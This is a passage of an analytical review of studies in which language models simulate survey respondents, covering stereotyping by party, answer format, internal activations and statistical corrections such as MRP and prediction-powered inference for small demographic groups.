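Wang and colleagues also argue that training rewards a model for producing the most likely text, which erases differences within a group. The models they tested gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of five categories of opinion. When GPT-4's temperature was raised, its answers turned into nonsense before they covered as wide a range of opinion as people's.

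The evidence for narrow answers is good, but the proposed cause is doubtful. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, penalises a model by

loss = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

where pᵢ is how often each continuation really occurs and qᵢ is the probability the model gives it. Suppose 70% of a group's texts support a policy and 30% oppose it. A model that assigns 70% and 30% has an average loss of 0.61, while one that puts 99% on support has a loss of 1.39. The objective therefore rewards matching the real range of opinion.

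Something else must narrow the answers, and later training is a more likely cause than the temperature setting. All four models had gone through later training, and the researchers suspect it in the GPT models. A temperature of zero, which Kim and colleagues used where they could, would also narrow the answers, but Wang and colleagues used the default of 1.

The argument also doesn't carry over to models that state a whole distribution, because the most likely set of numbers for such a model to write need not describe a group whose members agree. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that the members of their simulated groups disagreed too much. They measured the spread of answers by entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer. It was too high by 0.18 for profiles with one trait, 0.21 for two and 0.23 for three. By comparison, on the question about worry over paying bills,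 entropy is 1.08 for the whole population and 0.98 for high earners. Part of the excess came from simulated people who refused to answer, but between 0.09 and 0.13 remained when they were excluded.

The percentages a model states for a group could still reflect an outsider's view, since outsiders can guess percentages too. Researchers could test this directly by asking other Americans how Black Republicans divide on an issue and checking whether the model's figures are closer to those guesses or to Black Republicans' own survey answers.

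### Party stereotypes

The evidence of stereotyping is strongest for party identity. Shor and colleagues fitted the same regression to real and simulated answers on 30 policy questions to see how much each trait contributed to people's positions. Party contributed far more to the simulated answers than to the real ones.

The researchers also placed real and simulated respondents on a single left–right scale. In 26 of 27 models, the simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was wider than the real one, by 94% in GPT-5 mini and 256% in Claude 3 Haiku. The median excess was higher for large open models (264%) than for small ones (120%).

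Their breakdown for GPT-3.5 Turbo gives errors for combined groups:

| Group | Real respondents | Average error over 30 issues |
|---|---|---|
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 points |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 points |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 points |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 points |

The errors depend more on party than on race. They are also slightly smaller for Black Republicans than for White Republicans, which does not fit the researchers' claim that models do much worse on rare groups.

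Another column supports that claim better. It appears to show how often the simulated majority took the same side as the real one, which was on 83% of issues for White Republicans but only 50% for Black Republicans. A model that assigns the standard Republican position to every Republican would produce this result if Black Republicans often hold a different one. However, a sample of 121 has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the real majority is uncertain on closely divided issues.

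Party stereotypes cannot explain all the errors. In Rennard and Xypolopoulos's data, age, education and income usually outweighed party when a profile combined them, which would not happen if the model simply reduced people to their party. Party did usually outweigh race and religion, but so did every other trait tested.

### Memorised survey tables

A model would also appear to drop a trait if it were repeating memorised tables that break opinion down by only one trait. Shor and colleagues cannot rule out memorisation in their results, because they deliberately chose a 2021 survey, which was old enough that all their models' training data could include it.

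Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested whether accurate single-trait estimates went with more dropping, and they give three other reasons to doubt that memorisation explains their results. One is that the models' single-trait estimates were 1.8 to 4 times as far from the survey results as sampling noise would explain, so the models were not copying the survey tables.

Their other two reasons are weaker. They argue that models could not have copied the neglect of race and religion from tables that cover one trait at a time, because it appears only when a prompt combines several traits. But if the training text has more tables by age and gender than by religion, memorisation could still lead a model to give age and gender more weight. They also found the neglect with a prompt that looked nothing like the published dataset, but a model may reproduce a memorised figure without seeing its original format.

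Exact copying is therefore very unlikely, though the models could still have a vaguer memory of how Republicans or women usually answer. Memorisation would tend to make estimates more accurate, so it is a poor explanation for large errors.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A model's answers alone cannot show whether it lacks information about Black Republicans or has the information but does not use it. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) looked for this information inside Mistral-7B, a small open model. A model turns the words of a prompt into long lists of numbers called activations. Mistral-7B computes these in 32 successive layers, each with 32 attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones.

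Robbani distinguishes three properties of how a language model represents identities. An identity is readable if a simple statistical model, called a probe, can predict a group's survey answers from the language model's activations. The activations are faithful if groups that disagree strongly in real life are also far apart inside the language model. The language model uses the information if changing it changes the answer.

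Earlier work had shown that identity can be read from models' internal states. *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (Jahanparast, Hong and Chang) probed those states for the opinions of 22 demographic groups. The resulting estimates matched human answers 52% to 66% better than the models' outputs did. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) uses similar internal information to improve predictions of people's preferences.

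To test faithfulness, Robbani took 169 groups defined by two traits, such as Asian Hindus, and measured how far apart each pair of groups was in Pew surveys and in the activations. A correlation of 1 would mean both measures rank the pairs identically. The table gives the correlation for the best attention head, corrected for the advantage of picking the best of about a thousand. The last column shows how far the model's answers moved when the prompt described a different group.

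| Traits combined | Match with real differences | Movement of answers, as a share of their error |
|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 2.6% |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 1.0% |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 1.6% |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 3.6% |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 9.2% |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 1.2% |

The three combinations with race had the weakest matches, which also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. For race and religion, the best head's correlation was 0.45 with one phrasing and 0.16 with another. That combination was also the weakest in a second model, Qwen3-8B, even after further training meant to improve how it simulates people.

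These correlations come from prompts that stated an identity without asking a question. When Robbani added a survey question, the correlations fell in five of the six combinations. For race and party, one head's correlation dropped from 0.59 to 0.17. Much of the faithful structure is therefore missing when the model has to answer.

### Whether the answer uses it

Robbani's main result is that replacing the whole identity in the prompt moves the model's answers by less than 2% of their error. This figure is based on accuracy. Describing the right group instead of another one brought the answer closer to that group's real opinion by about 0.004 on the answer scale, while the average error was 0.37. The figure would therefore be small even if the answers moved a lot without becoming more accurate. The table also gives a direct measure of the movement, which averaged 3.2%, so the answers do change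 very little.

Most of the model's error is unrelated to the group, so any change looks small by comparison. In one example, adults aged 18 to 29 differed from those aged 50 to 64 by 11 points in the survey and by 1.7 points in the model's estimates. The model reproduced about 15% of the real difference, which is poor but well above 2%.

The result also does not apply to every model and method. Robbani read the answers from option probabilities, while Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked an untuned Llama model for whole distributions. That model's answers for groups within a trait, such as different religions, differed by 0.19 to 0.23 in total variation distance, compared with real differences of 0.07 to 0.15. Some of the excess is random variation between runs, but the model clearly responded to identity.

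Robbani also tried to steer Mistral-7B by replacing its activations at the identity words in a prompt about one group with those from a prompt about another. If the model used these activations, its answer should have moved towards the second group's real opinion. Replacing the output of all 32 heads in layer 11 had a clear effect only for the combination of race and ideology, where the effect was 42% as large as that of rewriting the prompt. The test did not separate the two traits, so ideology may account for the whole effect. The combination of age and party had one of the most faithful representations, but showed no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests.

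Steering could also make answers worse. Replacing only the output of one head in layer 11 never helped, and for race and religion it pushed answers slightly away from the target group's real opinion. That head would be an obvious target for correcting a model, because it matched real group differences to some degree for all six combinations. Making the change to the whole layer five times as strong also made answers worse in all three combinations tested. Robbani ran these interventions only on Mistral-7B and mostly one layer at a time, so they could have missed information spread across several layers.

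Jahanparast and colleagues had more success. They first split the activations into more specific features, some of which responded to particular groups. Changing those features moved the models' answers towards or away from the groups' opinions. They traced the gap between the information inside the models and the models' answers to the last step, where the model converts activations into word probabilities.

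Much of this hidden knowledge may be about how people in general answer a question, more than how a particular group does. Robbani found that probes came closer to a group's survey answers than the model's own answers did, but the average of the other groups' real answers came closer still. For age and party, the error was 0.300 for the model, 0.211 for the best probe and 0.133 for that average. The probes were also almost useless for ranking groups on a single question. Their correlation with the real ranking was between −0.05 and 0.07, although the survey was precise enough to allow a correlation above 0.8. Reading a model's activations might improve a national estimate, but in this model it would not show whether Black Republicans are more supportive than White ones.

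### Before and after tuning

Developers first produce a base model by training it to predict large amounts of text. They then tune it on example answers and human preferences so that it follows instructions and avoids offensive replies. This second stage discourages generalisations about race and religion, so it is a plausible cause when a model gives those traits too little weight.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, whose base and tuned versions are public. A base model continues text instead of following instructions, so they wrote the task as a database of survey records for it to complete. They gave the tuned version the same prompt and then the usual chat prompt. The table shows how much less often each trait survived in a two-trait profile than it should have, based on the human data.

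| Version | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, database prompt | −10.8 points | −5.3 points |
| Tuned model, database prompt | −10.2 points | −5.9 points |
| Tuned model, chat prompt | −10.2 points | −6.3 points |

Tuning did not create the neglect of race, though it may have deepened or reduced it somewhat (the confidence interval for its effect runs from −3.5 to +4.7 points). Mistral-7B's base version also neglected race, by 7.3 points, and religion, by 3.6. That comparison used only two survey waves and could reliably detect only changes larger than 5 points, so the effect of tuning on the neglect of religion remains unclear.

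The cause must lie in the first stage of training, but the experiment does not identify it. The training text may rarely connect opinions with race, as Wang and colleagues' argument suggests, or the model may fail to learn connections that the text contains.

Tuning can still cause other errors, such as the losses for Black people and women that Occhipinti and colleagues found only in tuned models. Robbani found that the tuned version of Mistral-7B had nearly twice the average error of the untuned version, although its small changes between groups more often went in the right direction.

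This evidence does not settle the question for closed models such as GPT-5.5, because outside researchers cannot run their base versions. Tuning may matter more in those models, since Morris and Leff had to work around safeguards in GPT-5.2.

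## Why the studies reach opposite findings

Researchers report errors in opposite directions in large part because they designed their studies differently, not because of what happens inside a model. Pew's digital twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups, while Verasight's simulated voters differed too little. Kim and colleagues found too little variety among simulated people, while Rennard and Xypolopoulos found too much within simulated groups. These two teams also seem to disagree about real people, since one reports a gender pattern that reverses among Black Americans and the other finds that the effects of different identities mostly add up. Study design explains part of that disagreement too.

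### How the answer format changes a gap

Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another support a policy, and a model has learned both figures correctly. A researcher who records only the model's most likely answer for each persona finds 100% support in the first group and 0% in the second. A researcher who asks the same model for percentages may get figures closer to 50%, such as 52% and 48%.

| | First group | Second group | Gap | Entropy within each group |
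|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real opinion | 55% | 45% | 10 points | 0.688 |
| Likeliest answer | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 0 |
| Stated percentages | 52% | 48% | 4 points | 0.692 |

The first method multiplies the gap by ten and removes all disagreement within the groups. The second cuts the gap by more than half and leaves slightly too much disagreement within the groups. Two teams using different methods could therefore publish opposite findings about the same model.

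Using only the most likely answer can also hide a gap between groups. If real support were 65% in one group and 55% in the other, the most likely answer in both would be yes, and the simulated gap would be zero. When the most likely answer differs between the groups, the simulated gap is larger than the real one. Detailed profiles reduce these distortions, because members of a group then differ in other traits and may have different most likely answers.

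At a temperature of zero, a model gives its most likely answer, and Kim and colleagues used that setting for every model that allowed it. Their models halved the difference between women and men but widened the one between very conservative and moderate people. This roughly fits the example, since ideology changes the most likely answer on climate for many personas, while gender changes it for few. But the example also predicts a smaller difference between Black and White respondents, and the models doubled it.

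Kim and colleagues tested whether temperature mattered and found that each of their four small models had the same mean and standard deviation, to three decimals, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. However, the test used prompts without personas, and another setting may have hidden any effect. In the main experiment, they set top_p to 0.1, which limits a model to the most likely options needed to reach a combined probability of 10%. With six options at most, the likeliest one has a probability of at least 17%, so the model can choose only that one at any of these temperatures. If the test used the same top_p setting, changing the temperature could not have affected the results.

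### Compression and exaggeration in the same sample

A simulated sample can vary too little overall while its parties stand too far apart. With two parties of equal size, the variance of everyone's answers has two parts:

total variance = variance within parties + (gap between parties)² / 4

Suppose two equally sized parties' average answers to a survey question are 1 point apart, and the standard deviation within each party is 1. The total variance is 1 within parties plus 0.25 between them, or 1.25, so party accounts for 20% of it. Now suppose a model widens the gap to 1.6 points and shrinks the standard deviation within each party to 0.6. The total variance falls to 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00, and party accounts for 64% of it. A researcher who measures total variance would find that the model understates it by 20%, while one who compares the party averages would find that the model overstates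 the gap by 60%.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found this combination in real data. The researchers gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of respondents to three American surveys. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.39 to 2.23 times the real one, while the standard deviation within parties was only 0.41 to 0.91 times the real one. Correlations between answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong as among real respondents. The simulated partisans followed the party line on nearly everything. The climate study shows a milder form of the same combination, with too little variance overall but too wide a gap between very liberal and very conservative people.

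GPT-6.1-Sol, the newest OpenAI model in the study, had the most extreme figures. This may be partly because it was the only model to answer all of a persona's questions in a single call. Its results also cover only one survey.

Format may also help explain Verasight's results. Its system for simulating whole polls asked the model how likely each answer was, which invites the cautious percentages in the example, and it pulled every party towards an even split. (Verasight's mismatched predictions of party and vote are another likely cause.)

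Rennard and Xypolopoulos also asked for distributions but found exaggerated differences by gender and party. Random variation between runs inflates their measure and could account for much of the apparent exaggeration by gender. Averaging several runs before measuring the distance would show how much of it comes from this variation.

### Both formats on the same questions

*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* provides the most direct evidence on format. It compared two formats by having GPT-4o-mini predict how 20 groups, each a combination of race, gender and ideology, answered 84 policy questions, for a total of 1,680 distributions. The questions came from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans. In one format, the model answered each question 20 times as a member of the group, justifying each answer. In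 the other, it stated the group's whole distribution in one call.

The stated distribution was closer to the real one in 77.3% of cases, and its average answer was closer in 72.7%. The formats also had opposite errors in spread. The standard deviation of the persona answers was 0.423 too small on average, because all 20 calls often returned the same option. For stated distributions it was 0.042 too large. (These figures seem to be in answer steps, since some of the published differences are impossible on a scale from 0 to 1.)

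With only 20 calls, even a perfect simulator would miss an even split on a yes-or-no question by about 9 points on average. But that sampling error would still leave a mixture of answers, so it cannot explain 20 identical ones. Persona answers sometimes did better when the real group was close to unanimous, as the example would suggest.

The contrast can be much larger when there are many options. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 persona-style calls asking Llama 3.3 to choose a travel destination produced two different places, while one request for a distribution produced 35. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 did not fix the lack of variety in the persona-style answers. The count of 35 only measures variety, however, so it can't show whether travellers would choose those places.

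Option probabilities behave more like repeated answers than like stated percentages. Lutz and colleagues asked OLMo-7B, a small open model, each question 100 times and found that the answers closely matched its option probabilities. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that option probabilities are usually concentrated on fewer answers than real opinion is. It uses stated percentages instead, citing an earlier comparison in which they performed best.

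### Too little variety or too much

Rennard and Xypolopoulos found 0.18 to 0.23 nats of excess entropy in simulated groups' answers. Nats are the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. An even split between two options has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

An excess of 0.18 nats is substantial. A real group that splits 80 to 20 has an entropy of 0.50, and adding 0.18 gives 0.68, the entropy of a 58 to 42 split. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally popular options that would produce the same spread. By that measure, an excess of 0.18 to 0.23 nats equals 20% to 26% more options (e^0.18 = 1.20 and e^0.23 = 1.26). Without the simulated refusals, the increase is 9% to 14%.

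Answer format explains most of the conflict with studies that found too little variety. Rennard and Xypolopoulos got their main results by asking models, mostly GPT-4o-mini, to state the distribution of answers. That model gave slightly too much spread in this format and far too little when it answered as individuals. Rennard and Xypolopoulos also note that their tests with single personas and option probabilities gave more concentrated answers than their main method.

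Raising the temperature adds the wrong kind of variety. Real people differ from one another but mostly repeat their own answers when asked again. Bang and colleagues compared simulated people with respondents who had answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. When they used the usual ways of adding variety, including a higher temperature, the personas from Qwen, one of their open models, were only 33% to 59% as consistent as the respondents. When the researchers made the personas as consistent as people, the personas in each party converged on that party's most common answers.

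One paper proposes a method that gives each persona lasting differences, such as how closely it follows politics and where it departs from its party. In its tests, when personas were as consistent as people, this method reproduced the correlations between answers better than six other kinds of persona, with both models on all three surveys. Its errors were still larger than the differences between two samples of real people.

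### Plausible percentages and implausible people

A simulation can match the percentages on every question even if none of its simulated people has the same combination of views as a real person. Suppose half of a group supports both higher taxes and gun control, and the other half supports neither. A model could match both percentages by simulating one half as supporting only higher taxes and the other half as supporting only gun control.

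Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested for this. They used 100 questions from each of two surveys, the American part of the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies. They formed groups by combining up to eight traits and kept those with at least 100 real members. Six models each simulated 100 people per group, and the researchers calculated:

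coverage gap = distance from real people to the nearest simulated person / distance from real people to the nearest other real person

Both distances are 95th percentiles, so the score reflects the people who are hardest to match. A second sample of real people scores 1.00. The models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the first survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the second. A method that draws each answer separately from the group's real percentages came closer to 1.00, scoring 1.16 and 1.25, even though it ignores all connections between a person's answers. It had the advantage of using real answers from the groups under test.

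The researchers then measured the opposite distance, from simulated people to the nearest real one. On the election survey, the people simulated by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 and Llama 3.3 were unusually close to some real respondents but left others without a close match. GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss produced people unlike any in the survey. All six models received the same kinds of prompt, so prompt format cannot explain every disagreement between studies, and the choice of model also matters.

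Raising a model's temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 changed its coverage gap by at most 0.033 and produced more simulated people unlike any real respondent. Simulating more people helped only slowly. With 10,000 per group, the three open models tested at that sample size still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on a subset of the first survey.

### Prompt wording and model updates

Wording usually mattered less than format. In the comparison on 84 questions, asking for reasoning, or reminding the model that a distribution need not be symmetrical, changed the average distance from real opinion by at most 0.003. Switching from personas to stated distributions changed it by 0.107. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos described the task as work for an expert researcher, a neutral survey simulator or a simulator of individual people, the rate at which a single trait's error came out ahead in their own comparison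 changed by only about two points.

Some effects of wording are larger. Lutz and colleagues found that prompts using names and an interview format made personas less likely to rely on stereotypes when describing themselves, such as Middle Eastern personas mentioning faith.

A developer can change the results even when the prompt stays the same. In 2023, political scientists gave ChatGPT the profiles of 7,530 participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies and asked it how warmly each person felt towards various groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overall averages were close to the real ones, but the answers varied too little. Simulated partisans were too extreme, often by 10 to 20 points, especially Black Republicans. When the researchers estimated how each trait related to these feelings, 48% of the simulated relationships differed detectably from the real ones, and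 about a third of those ran in the opposite direction.

They ran a simpler prompt in April, June and July of that year. The June answers were close to the April ones. By July, after OpenAI had updated the model, the coldest ratings had become warmer and the warmest ones cooler, so the same study would have found more extreme opinions in April than in July.

### Does the gender difference reverse?

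The third conflict is about real people as well as models. The climate study implies that Black women are about 0.021 less concerned than Black men, while women overall are 0.043 more concerned than men. Rennard and Xypolopoulos, however, found that adding up the effects of separate identities predicts combined groups' opinions well.

The climate figures give a rough size for the possible exception. If half of each racial group are women, adding the separate effects of race and gender puts Black women about 0.022 above the average for Black respondents, but the survey puts them about 0.011 below it. The difference, or interaction, is therefore about −0.03. One step on a four-option question equals 0.20 in the published numbers, so the interaction is equivalent to 16 of every 100 Black women answering one step lower than expected from adding the two effects.

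An interaction of that size would matter to a climate campaign, but 20 questions about one combined group would make up fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the Pew comparisons. Addition also counts as the best predictor in those comparisons whenever its estimate is closer than the estimate from either trait alone, which can happen even when it misses a moderate interaction.

The Pew results leave some room for exceptions to the additive pattern. Real groups scored 4.9 points below a perfectly additive population when each combined group had at least 100 members, and 4.7 points below when each had at least 200. The additive benchmark already allows for ordinary sampling noise, so that noise does not explain the gap. The gap may come from the further noise that survey weighting adds, or from real interactions between identities on some questions.

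The climate evidence has the opposite weakness, because all 20 questions concern one issue. People who worry about global warming tend to support policies against it. The sample has only 105 Black respondents, and if it happened to include a few unusually concerned Black men, they would affect the results on most of the questions. The 20 questions are therefore much weaker evidence than 20 on unrelated subjects would be.

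The two teams agree more closely about the models. Rennard and Xypolopoulos's models often took account of gender but ignored race. A simulation that did this would make women more concerned than men in every racial group, which is the pattern in the climate study. But the models in the climate study did not ignore race altogether, since they overstated the difference between Black and White respondents.

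More human data could settle whether the reversal is real. Judging from the published standard errors, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.021 between Black women and Black men would require about 840 Black respondents. The climate survey has 105 per wave, so it would need eight waves, or four years of interviews, most of which already exist. A Pew wave with climate questions could also give a usable estimate if it matched the size of Pew's largest, which had 10,221 respondents, perhaps 600 of them Black women. Researchers should calculate the signed interaction for Black women separately instead of averaging it with thousands of others.

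### What to check in a study

These conflicts suggest several things to look for before relying on a study of simulated opinion:

- The report should state the answer format, the temperature and related settings, and the number of calls per group. Results from two formats on the same questions are much more informative than results from one.
- Differences between groups and variety within them need separate figures. The differences should have a sign, so that a reader can tell compression from exaggeration.
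- Every combined group needs a count of real respondents and an estimate of the error that a perfect simulator would show. Repeated runs should show how much the model's own answers vary.
- A simple alternative should face the same test, such as the population average or the sum of real single-trait differences. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate on the World Values Survey than a prediction from demographics and real answers.
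- A claim about an interaction needs a direct test of that interaction, the number of other interactions the researchers tested, and preferably a plan published in advance.
- If a client will study how opinions go together, accurate percentages for each question are not enough. The simulated people should also resemble real ones across all their answers.
- The exact model version and the dates of the runs should be on record. Rennard and Xypolopoulos, for example, warn that they could reach GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 only under general names, which a provider can later point to a different version.
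- At least some of the human answers should be newer than the simulation, so that the model cannot have memorised them. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a test of this kind with a preregistered plan. The simulation ranked 22 questions by their average answer fairly well (a correlation of 0.71) and anticipated group differences for three of the four traits tested. Its simulated respondents still agreed with one another more than people did.

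## Statistical corrections and how far they reach small groups

A pollster who has surveyed only thirty Black Republicans can use several statistical methods to combine their answers with outside information, and some of these methods can include a language model's estimates. To be useful, a method has to narrow the 18-point margin of error that comes with thirty respondents without pulling the estimate towards some other group's opinion.

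### Borrowing strength from larger groups

The standard tool for small groups, multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), has three steps:

1. Fit a regression to all respondents, with an effect for each age group, race, gender, party and so on. The regression shrinks each effect towards the average, and shrinks it more when few respondents have the trait.
2. Use the regression to predict support in every cell, meaning every full combination of the traits, including cells with no respondents.
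3. Average the cells that make up the group, weighting each by its population in the census.

The last step is

group estimate = Σ N_c p_c / Σ N_c

where N_c is the number of people in cell c and p_c is the predicted support there. If a country has 1 million younger Black women at 60% and 3 million older ones at 72%, the estimate for Black women is 69%. As *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data with potential applications to health disparities* (2023) explains, the regression borrows information across subgroups, which steadies the estimates for those with few or no respondents.

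How much the thirty Black Republicans count towards their own estimate depends on how large interactions usually are. In a simplified version of the regression, the weight on their own answers is

n / (n + k), where k = p(1 − p) / τ²

and τ is the typical size of an interaction. Suppose half of the thirty support a policy, the separate effects of race and party predict 40%, and interactions are typically about 5 points. Then k is 0.25 / 0.05² = 100, the weight is 30 / 130 = 0.23, and the estimate is 42%. If the separate effects are accurate, the margin of error falls from 18 points to 8.6, as if the pollster had interviewed 130 Black Republicans.

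The method works this well only because τ is small, and the near-additivity that Rennard and Xypolopoulos found among real Americans suggests that it usually is. The method fails when there is a true interaction. If Black Republicans support the policy at 50%, the estimate will still average 42%, because the answers of only thirty people get little weight relative to the prediction from everyone else's. With 300 respondents in the group, the weight on their own answers rises to 0.75 and the average estimate to 47.5%. A regression without interaction terms would stay near 40% at any sample size.

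Howard Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, measured the benefit of multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) on a Korean survey of media use. The study estimated what share of each of 14 sex and age groups used services such as YouTube. With 100 respondents, or about seven per group, MRP was as accurate as plain group percentages from about 384 respondents. However, its 95% intervals were too narrow. They contained the real figure 86% of the time with 50 respondents and only 82% with 800, because extra data narrows an interval without removing the regression's bias.

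MRP also needs the population of every cell, but a census office may publish only separate totals. If a district is 30% Black and 50% female, Black women could make up anywhere from 0% to 30% of its population. *Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) calculates the full range of opinion estimates that the separate totals allow, showing how much the estimates depend on guesses about the combinations. The problem is worse for Black Republicans because the US census does not ask about party.

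### Respondents from social media

In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch (2025) used a language model to supply the data for the first step of MRP. Before the 2020 US election, they collected Twitter (now X) accounts that had posted about Donald Trump or Joe Biden. GPT-3.5 read each user's profile and last ten posts, then guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, income, education and votes in 2016 and 2020. Unlike in silicon sampling, each row describes a real account holder, although the model fills in the answers.

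With 4,459 Twitter users, the typical error on the gap between the two main candidates in a state was 6 points, compared with 5 for the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight and 3 for the same regression using interviews from the American National Election Studies. Twitter users leaned Democratic, so Cerina and Duch adjusted the regression to national polling averages, which meant the method still relied on pollsters' interviews. State results are also fairly easy to predict, since adding the true national swing to each state's 2016 result gave an error of 3 points as well.

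Those results do not carry over to Black women. The regression includes no interaction between race and gender, so it would miss any that exists. The labels can also be wrong. Cerina and Duch estimate that replacing a human labeller with GPT-3.5 would move 590 of every 1,000 users into the top income bracket and 183 into the college-educated group, though it would barely change the ethnic mix. A wrong label assigns a real person's vote to the wrong demographic group. The state total can still be accurate, because the person still lives in the same state, but an estimate for low-income Black women may not be. The election result cannot reveal this error, because no official count shows how low-income Black women voted.

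The typical error rose to 10 points when the researchers used a larger sample of 30,154 users, labelled from as few as five posts each. The 90% intervals contained the true gap in only 14% of states, compared with 65% for the smaller sample.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach keeps the human answers as the standard and uses the model only to reduce the noise in them. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, recommend treating a model's predictions as potentially informative observations alongside a human gold standard. The statistical method behind this is prediction-powered inference. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give its basic form:

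estimate = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first term averages the model's predictions, f, over a large file of N profiles. The second averages the difference between the human answer, y, and the model's prediction for the n people the pollster interviewed. Suppose the model predicts 58% support across 10,000 profiles of Black Republicans. For the 30 in the survey, it predicts 60% support, but only 50% actually support the policy. The corrected estimate is 58 + (50 − 60) = 48%. If the model's prediction is 10 points too high for everyone in the group, the correction cancels the error.

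The variance is approximately

Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

With a large enough file of profiles, the first part is negligible. The method then beats a plain survey only if the differences y − f vary less than the answers themselves. A weak model makes them vary more, so statisticians multiply the predictions by a weight. With the best weight, the variance is

(Var(y)/n) × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between real and predicted answers within the group. For thirty Black Republicans and a correlation of 0.3, 1 − r² is 0.91. The estimate is then as precise as one from 30 / 0.91 = 33 people, a gain of three respondents. The margin of error falls from 17.9 points to 17.1.

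Even three is optimistic, because the pollster has to estimate the best weight from the same thirty people. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives exactly how much error this adds when data are normally distributed. Survey answers are not, but the formulas are still a reasonable guide. The table shows how many ordinary respondents the thirty are worth after the correction.

| Choice of weight | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
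|---|---|---|---|
| Best weight, already known | 31.3 | 33.0 | 40.0 |
| Weight from the same thirty people | 30.1 | 31.7 | 37.8 |
| Weight from one half, estimate from the other, then swapped | 29.0 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| No weighting, equally varied predictions | 18.8 | 21.4 | 30.0 |

The digital twins in the Columbia studies had a typical correlation of about 0.2. At that level, the pollster would gain almost nothing here and could lose a respondent. The pollster splits the sample in half because, as Mani and colleagues show, using the same people for both tasks makes the usual calculation always give a narrower margin of error than the plain survey, even if the true error has grown.

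The correlation also has to come from differences within the group. If the prompt contains only "Black" and "Republican" and the model predicts 58% for everyone, the formula gives 58 + (50 − 58) = 50%, which is the human average, so the model has added nothing. It can help only by predicting how answers differ among Black Republicans, for instance by age or income.

Wei and Zhu tested the method on 37 opinion questions from the 2022 General Social Survey, using 3.4 million profiles from the American Community Survey, a large annual census survey. The best language model improved estimates of the national average by as much as adding 2.8% more respondents would. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.17 with people's actual answers. In a group of thirty people, the same gain would equal less than one extra interview. Ordinary machine learning models trained on survey answers added the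 equivalent of 6.5% to 7.5% more respondents. The census data record race and gender but not party, so the method could improve estimates for Black women but not for Black Republicans.

Language models are more useful for questions that nobody has asked before. For self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with real answers. An ordinary predictive model reached 0.33 after training on 100 people's answers and 0.46 after training on 1,000. But health follows age and income more closely than most opinions do. Wei and Zhu also warn that very small subgroup samples can make the correction unstable.

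### One correction for everyone

A pollster short of Black respondents might estimate the model's bias from the whole sample and subtract it from every group's estimate. The whole sample is large, so this correction has little noise. But a group's remaining error is its own bias minus the population's, and the two may have little to do with each other. Verasight's first test shows this for disapproval of Trump:

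| | Real | Model | Error | Error after subtracting 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 55% | 60% | +5 | 0 |
| Black respondents | 70% | 85% | +15 | +10 |
| Hispanic respondents | 66% | 62% | −4 | −9 |

The correction fixes the overall estimate, but it leaves most of the error for Black respondents and more than doubles the error for Hispanic respondents. The estimated gap between the two groups stays at 23 points, when the real gap is 4. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, proves the same result for the two arms of an experiment. A shared correction cancels when the researcher subtracts one arm from the other, so any difference in the model's bias between the arms remains in full.

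*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results from a single correction for the whole population in a US health survey. The correction reduced bias in six of seven subgroups, including by 37% for Mexican Americans and 49% for people earning $35,000 to $45,000, but increased it by 58% for women. Women are about half of the population, so a shared correction can fail large groups too.

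Mozer's remedy is to correct each group separately, as survey statisticians have long done routinely. For Black Republicans, the pollster would again have only thirty people, too few to estimate the group's own bias well, and a gain of at most three. A correction shared across groups would have enough data, but the bias it estimates may differ from the group's own.

### Simulated answers inside the regression

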